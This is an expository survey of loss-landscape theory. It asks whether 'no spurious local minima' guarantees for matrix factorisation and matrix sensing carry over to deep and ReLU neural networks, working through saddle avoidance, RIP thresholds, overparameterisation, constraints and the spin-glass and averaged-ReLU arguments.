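# Whether the landscape guarantees for matrix factorisation extend to deep neural networks

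## What a landscape guarantee says

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the training loss measures the mismatch. The training loss as a function of all the parameters is called the loss landscape. Each parameter setting is a location on the landscape, and the loss there is its height. Training methods mostly go downhill from a random location, guided by the local slope. If the landscape has many separate valleys, training could end in one where the loss is still high.

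Mathematicians have proved that many matrix factorisation problems have no poor local minima. These problems ask for two or more matrices whose product approximates a target matrix. Neural networks are also built from products of matrices, which raises the question of whether the proofs extend to them. The worry about poor local minima is old, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) trace the study of network landscapes back to the 1980s in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*.

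### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A feedforward network passes an input vector x through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Every layer but the last then adds a vector b of offsets and applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, to each entry of the result. With three layers the output is

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂).

A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The network's depth is its number of layers, and a layer's width is the number of entries in its output.

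Without its activation functions and offsets, the network becomes a deep linear network, f(x) = W₃W₂W₁x. It can represent only linear functions, so it has little practical use. But training it with the squared loss, on inputs that vary in every direction, is equivalent to factorising a matrix, as Kamber and Parhi (2026) point out in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*.

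The squared loss is the average of ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² over the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). To lower it, gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss at the current parameters θ and subtracts α times that gradient from θ, where α is the step size. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

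### Critical points

A critical point is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there stays there. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest possible loss. A local minimum is a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby setting, and it is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum.

A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. At a strict saddle, at least one direction has negative curvature, meaning that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue. At a non-strict saddle, no direction has negative curvature, and the loss decreases only through third- or higher-order terms. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2020) gives the example x₁² + x₂³. At the origin, its gradient is zero and its curvature is nonnegative in every direction,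 but the function decreases as x₂ moves from zero to negative values. Critical points without negative curvature are called second-order critical points. They include all local minima and all non-strict saddles, so first and second derivatives at a point are not always enough to distinguish the two.

A landscape is benign when every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a strict saddle. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) calls a landscape "partially benign" when only one of these conditions holds. People often shorten the full definition to "all local minima are global". Ma warns that leaving out the strict-saddle condition can produce "misleadingly strong statements", and several of the best-known theorems about networks prove only the first condition.

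### A nonconvex loss with no spurious minima

The smallest example, which Sun and colleagues also use, is the loss (vw − 1)² of a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer and a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. This loss is not convex, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0 while their midpoint, the origin, has loss 1. A convex function can never be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

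Its partial derivatives are 2w(vw − 1) with respect to v and 2v(vw − 1) with respect to w. Both vanish only when vw = 1 or v = w = 0. The points with vw = 1 form the two branches of a hyperbola, and all of them have loss 0, so they are global minima. At the origin, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −2 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. Moving away from the origin along the line w = v = t, the loss is 1 − 2t² + t⁴, which decreases at first, while along w = −v = t it is 1 + 2t² + t⁴, which increases. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, and the landscape is benign.

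The saddle comes from a symmetry. Flipping the sign of both weights leaves their product unchanged, so solutions come in pairs, on two branches with the saddle between them. Multiplying v by a constant and dividing w by it also leaves the product unchanged, so the minima form curves instead of isolated points. Larger networks have similar symmetries, such as swapping two neurons in a layer. Their losses are therefore not convex in general, and a guarantee has to allow for saddles.

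### Why a random start avoids strict saddles

On the toy loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the sum v + w by 1 + 2α(1 − vw) and the difference v − w by 1 − 2α(1 − vw). Near the origin vw is close to zero, so the sum grows by a factor of about 1 + 2α per step while the difference shrinks. A run can therefore converge to the origin only if the sum becomes exactly zero at some step. The sum is zero from the start on the line w = −v. It becomes zero after one step from points on the curve vw = 1 + 1/(2α), and after more steps from points on further curves. Together these curves have zero area, so a random start from any continuous distribution misses them with probability one.

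*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved the general statement for twice continuously differentiable functions whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, with a step size below 1/L. The proof has a local and a global part.

- Locally, one step multiplies a small displacement along each eigenvector of the Hessian by about 1 − αλ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. Negative curvature gives a factor above 1, so the run moves away. The stable manifold theorem, from the theory of dynamical systems, confines the exceptions near the saddle to a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume.
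- Globally, a start that converges to the saddle must enter that surface after some number of steps. With a step size below 1/L each step is a smooth, invertible map, so the starts that reach the surface after k steps also have zero volume, and adding up over all k still gives zero.

Two of the conditions were a problem for networks. The first theorem could rule out all saddles at once only if they were countable, for instance isolated from one another, but symmetric losses can have whole curves of them. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed that condition. The other condition, the bound L on the gradient's rate of change, excludes even (vw − 1)², whose gradient is cubic. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, showed without this bound that gradient descent avoids strict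 saddles for almost every step size on any twice continuously differentiable function. They also construct a function for which a step size of exactly 1 fails. It has a strict saddle at the origin and equals half the squared distance from the origin outside a disc of radius 2, so every start outside the disc lands on the saddle in one step. Almost any small change to the step size avoids this.

The losses of ReLU networks have kinks, so they are not twice differentiable. For these losses, the avoidance argument needs a different notion of strict saddle and separate proofs.

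If gradient descent from a random start converges, its limit is a critical point, and with probability one that point is not a strict saddle. On a benign landscape, all other critical points are global minima, so the limit is a global minimum. The argument fails if there are non-strict saddles, because gradient descent can converge to them from a set of starting points with positive volume. On the function x³, for example, gradient descent with step size α converges to 0 from every start between 0 and 1/(3α), although the function is lower at negative x.

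### What the guarantee leaves open

Sun and colleagues split the error of an optimisation run into two parts. The first is the gap between the loss when the run stops and the loss it would reach in unlimited time, assuming it converges. The second is the gap between that limit and the global minimum. A benign landscape removes the second gap but gives no bound on the first.

A landscape guarantee does not bound how long gradient descent takes to reach a minimum. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, caution that almost-sure convergence need not be fast. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a smooth function of d variables whose 2ᵈ local minima are mirror images of one another. From a random start in a cube, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in d to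 come near any of them. It passes d saddles in turn and comes closer to each than to the one before, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor. Adding a small random perturbation whenever the gradient is small reduces the number of steps to a polynomial in d. Because the function was built to be slow, the result limits what a general theorem can guarantee but does not settle the speed on any particular network. Progress can be even slower near non-strict saddles.

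A benign landscape also does not ensure that the run converges, since the parameters may grow without limit. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) considers the loss (xyz − 1)², which comes from a linear network with three single-weight layers and has no spurious local minimum. Along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss falls steadily as k increases, but only towards 1, while the second weight goes to infinity. The two-weight toy loss has a similar path, with v = k and w = −1/k². Gradient descent would not necessarily follow such a path, however. Gradient flow on the toy loss keeps both weights bounded, because v² − w² stays constant and the loss never rises.

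In networks with smooth activations, the weights can diverge even as the loss tends to zero. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved in *SAD Neural Networks* that gradient flow on such a network either converges to a critical point or diverges to infinity while its loss settles to a limit. They also showed that when the target is a polynomial of degree two or more and the network and dataset are large enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. There is then no global minimum, and any gradient flow that starts at a low enough loss diverges while its loss tends to zero. The result does not extend to ReLU networks, which have global minima in this setting. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, to the loss restores a global minimum but changes the landscape.

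Finally, a landscape guarantee concerns optimisation and doesn't show that the fitted network will predict well, because a global minimum of the training loss may do badly on new data. In the experiments in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), SGD started from initial weights constructed using only unlabelled training inputs. It fit the training set, but the resulting networks generalised poorly.

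### Spurious valleys

Some theorems about wide networks instead show that the loss has no spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a connected component of the set of parameter settings with loss at most c, for some level c, that contains no global minimum. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, note that a loss has no spurious valleys exactly when every parameter setting can be connected to a global minimum by a continuous path along which the loss never increases.

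The absence of spurious valleys does not rule out spurious local minima. On a slope with a level terrace partway down, every point in the interior of the terrace is a local minimum, since nothing nearby is lower, and a descent method that arrives there stops because the gradient is zero. Yet a path can cross the terrace without rising and continue down, so there is no spurious valley. The property does exclude strict spurious minima, which are lower than every other point nearby. Nor does the absence of spurious minima rule out spurious valleys. A curve that climbs from its global minimum over a hump and then falls forever towards some level above that minimum has a spurious valley but no spurious minimum. For such reasons Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), in *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support*, treat the two as independent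 questions.

### Which loss, and which kind of overparameterised

The empirical loss is measured on a finite dataset, while the population loss is averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. The population loss is often easier to analyse because it doesn't depend on a particular sample, and a guarantee for one loss can sometimes carry over to the other. Ma analyses a single neuron with an increasing activation and d weights. Its population loss has one local minimum, at the true weights. With n examples, every critical point of the empirical loss in a bounded region lies within a distance of order √(d/n) of the true weights, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is useful when there are far more examples than weights. Many modern networks have more weights than examples, so a result about one loss can't be assumed to hold for the other.

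Population results usually assume a teacher, a fixed network that generates the labels, and a student, the network trained to match it. "Overparameterised" then means that the student is wider than the teacher. In work on finite datasets, it means that the network is large relative to the number of examples. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), for instance, uses the word for shallow networks with at least as many hidden-layer parameters as training samples. A student with one more neuron than its teacher is overparameterised in the first sense, but on a large dataset it has far fewer parameters than the second sense requires.

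Extending the guarantee to neural networks therefore raises two questions. For which depths, activations, widths and objectives is every local minimum of the loss, empirical or population, a global minimum? When this holds, is every other critical point a strict saddle?

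## Why matrix factorisation has no spurious local minima, and where that fails

The simplest matrix factorisation problem starts from a symmetric matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, known as a positive semidefinite matrix. The task is to find one vector u whose outer product uuᵀ, the matrix with entries uᵢuⱼ, is as close as possible to M. The loss is

f(u) = ¼ ‖uuᵀ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² applied to a matrix is the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm). This landscape is benign, and the proof takes only a few lines of linear algebra.

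### The eigenvector proof

Ma proves the result for the same loss, up to a constant, by finding all the critical points and then checking the curvature at each. The gradient of f, ‖u‖²u − Mu, is zero when Mu = ‖u‖²u, so a critical point is either zero or an eigenvector of M whose squared length equals its eigenvalue λᵢ.

The Hessian is 2uuᵀ + ‖u‖²I − M, where I is the identity matrix. Let v₁ be a unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue λ₁, and suppose that u is a critical point with a smaller eigenvalue λᵢ. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the term 2uuᵀ contributes nothing in the direction v₁. The curvature in that direction is

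v₁ᵀ ∇²f(u) v₁ = λᵢ − λ₁ < 0.

At u = 0 the curvature towards v₁ is −λ₁, which is also negative unless M is zero. So the only critical points without negative curvature are the eigenvectors for λ₁, scaled to length √λ₁.

The critical points with eigenvalue λ₁ are all global minima. The loss grows without limit as ‖u‖ grows, so it has a global minimum, which must be one of these points because it is critical and has no negative curvature. A critical point with eigenvalue λᵢ has loss ¼(‖M‖² − λᵢ²), so all those with eigenvalue λ₁ have the same loss.

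For M = diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, there are five critical points:

| Critical point | Loss | Curvature along first axis | Curvature along second axis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5/4 | −2 | −1 | local maximum |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | strict saddle |
| (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0) | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | global minimum |

At (0, 1), u matches the smaller eigenvalue and misses the larger one. Moving to (a, 1) changes the loss to 1 − a²/2 + a⁴/4, which falls as soon as a moves away from 0 in either direction. The minimum loss is not zero because uuᵀ has rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector, while M has rank 2. The origin is a local maximum, but the usual definition counts it as a strict saddle because it has negative curvature, and a random start avoids it for the same reason it avoids other strict saddles.

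### Two different factors

A general matrix M, which need not be square, needs two factors, U and V, each with r columns. The loss is ½‖UVᵀ − M‖². The product UVᵀ can have any rank up to r, so r is called the search rank. This product is a two-layer linear network with r hidden neurons and weight matrices U and Vᵀ.

Singular values now replace eigenvalues. With one column in each factor, the nonzero critical points pair a left singular vector of M with the matching right one, and the product of their lengths is the singular value σᵢ. If we rescale the two vectors to equal length and move both towards the top singular pair by equal amounts, the curvature in that direction is σᵢ − σ₁, the same formula as before.

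With several columns there is another way to escape. Suppose one column is zero in both U and V, and let R = UVᵀ − M be the remaining error. Replacing the zero column of U with a small vector sa and that of V with sb changes the product by s²abᵀ and, to second order, the loss by s²aᵀRb. Unless R is zero, some choice of a and b makes this change negative. The loss can also be reduced if only the column of U is zero, provided the step in V is large compared with the step in U. The same is true if U has no zero column but its columns are linearly dependent. A point where the columns of U are linearly dependent is therefore either a perfect fit or a strict saddle.

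Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the whole landscape is benign for any target and any width, provided the training inputs vary in every direction. Earlier proofs of both halves of the guarantee also required certain eigenvalues computed from the data to be distinct, or added a penalty that keeps the two factors balanced. Such a penalty is convenient because the factors are not unique, since replacing U by UG and V by V(G⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the product unchanged. Zhu and colleagues first proved their result with a balancing penalty and then showed that the landscape stays benign without it.

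### When only some measurements are available

In many applications, M is only partly known. In matrix sensing, the data are n weighted sums, with known weights, of the entries of an unknown matrix M\* of low rank r\*. The loss is ½‖𝒜(UVᵀ − M\*)‖², where 𝒜(E) is the list of the same n weighted sums for a matrix E. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry. It is used in recommender systems, where most users have rated only a few items.

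The eigenvector proof does not extend directly, because setting the gradient to zero no longer gives an eigenvector equation. Ma therefore gives a second proof for full observation that does not require solving for the critical points. Let M = zzᵀ, where z has unit length, and let x be a critical point without negative curvature.

1. The gradient has no component along x, which gives ⟨x, z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴, where ⟨x, z⟩ is the inner product.
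2. The curvature along z is not negative, which gives ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3. With step 1, this means that ⟨x, z⟩ is not zero.
3. The gradient has no component along z, which gives ⟨x, z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. So x has length 1, and by step 1 it equals z or −z.

Each step concerns a sum over the entries of a matrix. A large enough random sample of entries gives nearly the same sum after rescaling, so the argument still holds with small errors. This requires that no single entry contribute too much to the sum. If M\* has only one nonzero entry, a random sample will probably miss it and contain only zeros. Ma excludes such cases by assuming that no entry of z is much larger than the others, a condition known as incoherence. The number of observed entries then has to grow only slightly faster than the number of rows, although the total number of entries is the square of the number of rows.

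*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2016) proved the guarantee for positive semidefinite matrix completion from any starting point, using a penalty that discourages large entries. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (Ge, Jin and Zheng, 2017) brought matrix sensing, matrix completion and a version with corrupted entries into one framework. It also covered products of two different factors by adding a penalty that keeps the factors balanced.

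The guarantee for matrix completion requires assumptions about which entries are observed. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs matrix completion problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve but whose factorised loss has exponentially many spurious local minima.

### The restricted isometry property

For matrix sensing, the standard assumption is the restricted isometry property (RIP). Measurements satisfy it at rank k with error constant δ if

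(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

for every matrix E of rank at most k. The measurements then nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, after a suitable rescaling. With δ = 0 at full rank, the problem is ordinary factorisation. Measurements with independent Gaussian weights satisfy RIP with high probability once their number reaches the order of k(d₁ + d₂)/δ², where d₁ and d₂ are the matrix dimensions.

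RIP needs to hold only for low ranks because the proofs compare a candidate product with the true matrix, and their difference has rank at most r + r\*. Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016), in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, showed that δ < 1/5 at rank 2r is enough to rule out spurious local minima for the symmetric product UUᵀ with exact measurements. Rotating the columns of U leaves UUᵀ unchanged, so the solutions form a continuous family. Their proof first finds the rotation that brings a solution closest to the critical point, then combines the gradient and curvature conditions to show that the two products are equal.

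Later work raised the limit. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that for a target of rank 1 the exact limit is 1/2. The general answer comes from McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*. With exact measurements, every second-order critical point of the UVᵀ loss recovers M\* if

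δ < 1 / (1 + √(r\*/r)) at rank r + r\*.

The threshold is 1/2 when the search rank equals the true rank, with RIP required at rank 2r\*, and rises to 2/3 when the search rank is four times the true rank, with RIP required at rank 5r\*. Both parts of the condition are sharp. Some measurements with an RIP constant at or above the threshold have spurious second-order critical points, and RIP at a rank below r + r\* is not enough in general.

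The theorem also covers weight decay. Among all pairs of factors with a given product, the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) is the sum of the product's singular values, which is a convex function of the product. With weight decay of strength λ, exact measurements and a fixed margin below the threshold, every second-order critical point has error at most of order λ√r\*. With noisy measurements, a larger search rank worsens the error bound only if λ is too small for the noise level.

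### Why extra columns help, and how they can hurt

In matrix sensing, overparameterisation means searching at a rank above the true rank. Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, give a short argument for one of its benefits in the symmetric case. Suppose a second-order critical point has a factor with a zero column. A small step in that column has no first-order effect on the product, so the sign of the curvature along the step depends only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. Since no direction has negative curvature, adding a positive semidefinite matrix to the product cannot lower the loss to first order. The loss is convex in the product, so the point is a global minimum.

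Spurious minima must therefore use every column. A larger search rank can still introduce them into a benign landscape, although this property and the rising threshold both seem to suggest that adding columns should eventually remove them. The threshold applies to δ at rank r + r\*, and δ cannot fall as the rank increases. If δ grows quickly, it can exceed the threshold even as the threshold rises.

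McRae and Zhang construct measurements that do this. The measurements preserve the size of a matrix exactly, except along one matrix G, where they shrink the squared size by a factor κ. G is a mixture of the true matrix and several unrelated rank-1 matrices of the opposite sign. Take a true matrix of rank 1, a search rank of 4 and κ = 7:

- With one column, only matrices of rank up to 2 matter. None of them is aligned closely enough with G for the distortion to be severe. After rescaling, δ is about 0.37, below the threshold of 1/2, so the landscape is benign.
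- With four columns, matrices of rank up to 5 matter, including G itself. Now δ is 0.75, above the threshold of 2/3, and there is a spurious local minimum.

At the spurious minimum, the product contains the four unrelated matrices, each with singular value 0.375, and nothing of the true matrix. The error lies almost entirely along G, where it hardly affects the measurements, so the loss is only 0.125 even though the squared distance from the true matrix is about 1.56. In the direction that turns a column towards the true matrix, the loss has curvature 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. As in the formula σᵢ − σ₁, 0.375 is the column's singular value and 0.25 is the pull towards the true matrix. With undistorted measurements the pull would be 1, but at 0.25 it is too weak to make the curvature negative.

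More generally, McRae and Zhang show that however small δ is at rank 2r\*, a spurious minimum can still appear if the search rank is large enough. They report that in the κ example, local optimisation from random starts occasionally ends at the spurious point. Several earlier analyses of small random initialisation with a carefully chosen stopping time require RIP only at ranks near r\*, even when the search rank is much larger, but they need a much smaller δ.

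### An experiment with Gaussian measurements

These measurements are designed to be difficult, so McRae and Zhang also tried random ones. They generated 50 by 51 matrices of true rank 2 and took 475 noiseless Gaussian measurements of each. They minimised the factorised loss from random starts, with tiny weight decay to make the global minimum unique, and averaged the recovery error over 50 draws of the measurements.

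McRae and Zhang observed a benign landscape with a search rank of 2, but spurious local minima appeared at a slightly larger search rank and disappeared at a much larger one. Known results partly explain why they disappeared. Once the search rank is at least the smaller dimension, here 50, the product can be any matrix, and every second-order critical point gives a solution of the convex problem. A dimension-counting theorem gives a guarantee from a search rank of about √(2n), or 31 columns here, but only after adding a small random linear term to the loss. Neither result explains why a few extra columns create spurious local minima, and McRae and Zhang leave that question open.

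The experiment shows that adding parameters can make a landscape worse even when the measurements are random. This matters for the claim that wide networks are easy to train because they have more parameters than they need. The experiment covers only one matrix size and one number of measurements, so it does not show how common the effect is.

Extra columns have a clearer benefit in phase retrieval, which recovers a vector from the magnitudes of its inner products with known vectors. RIP fails there unless the number of measurements is at least of order d², where d is the length of the vector, because a matrix built from one of the measurement vectors produces a far larger response than RIP allows. *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2026) proves that with Gaussian measurements the landscape is benign from order d log d measurements,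 even with one column. With order log d columns, order d measurements suffice. RIP is therefore sufficient for a benign landscape but not necessary. The proof relies on a special feature of phase retrieval, that every measurement matrix is positive semidefinite. In McRae's simulations with d = 50 and few measurements, three columns recovered the vector in all 100 trials, while one or two columns failed on some of the same problems.

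### Nonnegativity constraints

In clustering and image analysis, the entries of the factors often have to be nonnegative. With this constraint, the guarantee still holds when M has rank 1 and is fully observed. However, *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the guarantee fails for arbitrarily small δ > 0, at any search rank.

One of Zhang's examples needs only two variables. Let u = (a, b) with a and b nonnegative, and let the true matrix be diag(1, 0), so that the solution is (1, 0). For one choice of measurements, the loss is

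½‖uuᵀ − diag(1, 0)‖² + ¼(a² − 1)(b² − 2ab).

Here δ is about 0.43, below the threshold of 1/2, so the landscape without the constraint is benign. At the point (0, ½), the slope in b is zero and the curvature in b is positive. The slope in a is ¼, so decreasing a would lower the loss, and a descent path leads that way to (−1, 0), which is an equally good solution because it gives the same product. The constraint forbids negative a, so (0, ½) becomes a strict local minimum with a loss of about 0.47. Moving the spurious point closer to the origin gives similar examples with δ arbitrarily close to zero.

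If the true matrix has rank 2 or more, the guarantee can fail even when every entry is known. Consider three identical data points at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), with a search rank of 2. The matrix of their inner products is easy to factorise by giving each group its own column. Zhang's spurious minimum spreads the group of three equally over both columns, as three rows (1/√2, 1/√2), and leaves the fourth row at zero. Changing the fourth row to (s, t) alters the loss, to second order, by

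(3/2)(s + t)² − (s² + t²).

This expression is negative when s = −t, so the unconstrained problem has a direction that lowers the loss. But if s and t are both nonnegative, (s + t)² is at least s² + t², and every such change raises the loss. The same happens at any higher search rank if the large group has more points than there are columns.

Most proofs in this field analyse an exact base case and then show that small changes to it create no new second-order critical points. Zhang's examples show that this second step fails when the factors must be nonnegative. Nonnegative methods still often work well on clustering problems, and Zhang suggests that extra conditions, such as fixing the total size of the factors, may help prevent such failures.

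### Fixed patterns of zeros

A fixed pattern of zeros in the factors can also create spurious minima. A sparsely connected two-layer linear network has this form, since every missing connection is a weight fixed at zero. *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* gives a 2 by 2 example in which the target is diag(1, 2) and both X and Y in the product XYᵀ must have a zero in the top right corner. Setting X = diag(1, 2) and Y to the identity matches the target exactly.

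Now set x₂₁ = 2, y₂₁ = 1 and all other entries to zero. The product is diag(0, 2), which misses the entry 1 and has a loss of 1. To lower the loss, x₁₁y₁₁ would have to become positive. But x₁₁ also multiplies y₂₁, and y₁₁ also multiplies x₂₁, which creates unwanted entries off the diagonal. Write p = x₁₁y₁₁ and q = x₂₁y₂₁. Since the sum of two squares is at least twice the product of their absolute values, the loss near this point is at least

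1 + 2(q − 1)|p|.

Here q is close to 2, so the loss cannot fall below 1, and the point is a spurious local minimum.

Without the pattern, the second column of both factors would be spare, and putting a small t at the top of each would add t² to the missing entry without changing any other entry. The pattern fixes exactly those two top entries at zero. For the target with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the same pattern produces a spurious valley along which the weights can grow without limit.

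If the pattern of zeros divides the problem into non-overlapping blocks, each a full factorisation with its own parameters, the landscape is benign for every target. For general patterns, even finding a near-optimal solution is NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. But the landscape does not reliably show how hard a problem is, since the triangular pattern in the example corresponds to the LU decomposition, which has a polynomial-time algorithm.

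### What the proof uses

The factorisation argument has four ingredients, and a neural network may lack any of them.

- The output depends on the weights only through a product. The squared loss is convex in that product, so any spurious minimum must come from the way the weights combine. An activation function between the two matrices removes this property.
- A continuous group of transformations leaves the product unchanged. It allows a proof to rotate a solution into line with a critical point, or to gather unused capacity into a single empty column. Nonnegativity leaves only reorderings and positive rescalings of the columns in general, and the triangular pattern leaves only rescalings.
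- The loss is close to isotropic in the product, meaning that errors of equal size raise it by similar amounts in every direction that matters. RIP is the precise form of this condition in matrix sensing. Phase retrieval shows that other structure can sometimes replace it.
- At every critical point that is not a global minimum, one can write down a direction of negative curvature. For two factors, this is a step towards a missing singular vector or into an unused column. In a product of three or more matrices, the curvature of such a step can be zero.

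## Four answers to whether the guarantee extends

Researchers disagree about whether the guarantee for matrix factorisation extends to neural networks. Some think it does, at least approximately, because the local minima of a large network are nearly as good as the global minimum. Others think it doesn't, because nonlinear networks typically have spurious minima. A third group holds that a weaker guarantee applies, or that the full one holds if the network or the loss is changed. A fourth argues that local minima are the wrong thing to study.

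### The guarantee extends approximately

People who trained large networks had noticed that different random starts led to different solutions with very similar performance. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain this with a model from physics. They accepted that a large network has many spurious local minima, but argued that almost all of them have a loss close to the global minimum.

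Their starting point was a ReLU network with H layers of weights, one output and no offsets. Each ReLU works like a switch, so up to a constant factor the output is a sum over all paths p that lead from an input entry through one neuron in each layer to the output:

f(x) = Σₚ xₚ aₚ wₚ₁wₚ₂⋯wₚₕ.

Here xₚ is the input entry where the path starts, and wₚ₁ to wₚₕ are the H weights along it. The switch aₚ is 1 if every ReLU on the path is on and 0 otherwise. This formula is exact. Choromanska and colleagues then made several assumptions:

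- Each path has its own input, drawn independently from a normal distribution. In a real network, many paths start from the same input entry.
- Each path is active with the same probability ρ, independently of the inputs.
- The network has only Λ distinct weights, far fewer than its connections, and every ordered product of H of them appears about equally often.
- The average squared weight is fixed, so the weights lie on a sphere.

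Under these assumptions, two common classification losses reduce, up to constants, to

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, iₕ) wᵢ₁⋯wᵢₕ,

where the sum runs over all choices of H indices from 1 to Λ and the coefficients X are independent normal random numbers. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already worked out how many critical points this function has at each energy. For large Λ, the local minima almost certainly lie in a band between the global minimum, at −ΛE₀, and a threshold at −ΛE∞, where E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H). Critical points above the threshold are almost certainly saddles with many directions of negative curvature. The bottom of the band contains only local minima. Saddles with one direction of negative curvature appear a little higher up, then saddles with two, and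 so on. For H = 3, E∞ is about 1.633 and E₀ about 1.657, so the highest minima in the band are above the global minimum by only about 1.5% of its magnitude.

Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends in this band. They thought that barriers that grow with the size of the network would keep SGD from reaching the global minimum, but that this minimum wasn't worth finding because it often overfits.

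To test the analogy, they trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on shrunken images of handwritten digits. As the width increased, the rescaled test losses clustered more tightly, much as the energies did in their spin-glass simulations. The correlation between training and test loss also fell, from 0.76 to 0.41, which supported their view that the lowest training loss is not worth seeking.

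This only loosely supports the theory. The clustering was in test loss, while the theory concerns training loss. Also, a network with one hidden layer has H = 2, which makes the spin-glass function a quadratic form on a sphere. Its critical points are eigenvectors, and its local minima are all global, as in the simplest factorisation problem. The model has a band of spurious minima only when H is at least 3.

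### The independence assumption

In *Open Problem*, posed at the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) acknowledged that several of the assumptions behind the physicists' results were "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some could be dropped. They listed seven assumptions and marked two as unrealistic: that paths do not share inputs, and that a path's activity does not depend on the input.

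Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the spin-glass loss no longer includes the labels or the activation function. The random coefficients are symmetric, so multiplying them by a label of 1 or −1 does not change their distribution. The landscape is therefore the same whatever the network is meant to learn.

Kawaguchi kept only the assumption that each path is active with probability ρ, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging the output over the switches aₚ replaces each of them with ρ, and dividing by ρ then gives the output of a deep linear network with the same weights. Kawaguchi had just proved that every local minimum of such a network is global, so the same followed for the averaged ReLU network. This version kept the labels and allowed several outputs. Its conclusion was also stronger than the spin-glass model's because it ruled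 out spurious minima altogether. Kawaguchi concluded that training a deep model is harder than solving a convex problem, but not too hard, and acknowledged that a gap remained between theory and practice.

The remaining assumption, however, removes the main difficulty by treating the ReLU switches as independent of the data and weights. They cannot be independent, because a ReLU is on when its input is positive, and the data and weights determine that input. A neuron with one weight w and one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, shows the effect. Its loss is (1 − ReLU(w))². When w is negative, the neuron is off and the loss is 1. A small change to w leaves the loss at 1, so every negative w is a spurious local minimum. Under the independence assumption, the neuron would be on with probability ρ even at negative w. After averaging and rescaling, the output is w and the loss is (1 − w)², which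 is convex and has its only minimum at w = 1.

Averaging also restricts the network to linear functions, so its global minimum is no better than the best linear fit. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the averaged version computes x − x = 0. Kawaguchi's loss is also the squared error of the average output, which is smaller than the average squared error by the variance of the output over the switches. The analysis leaves out this variance, which depends on the weights.

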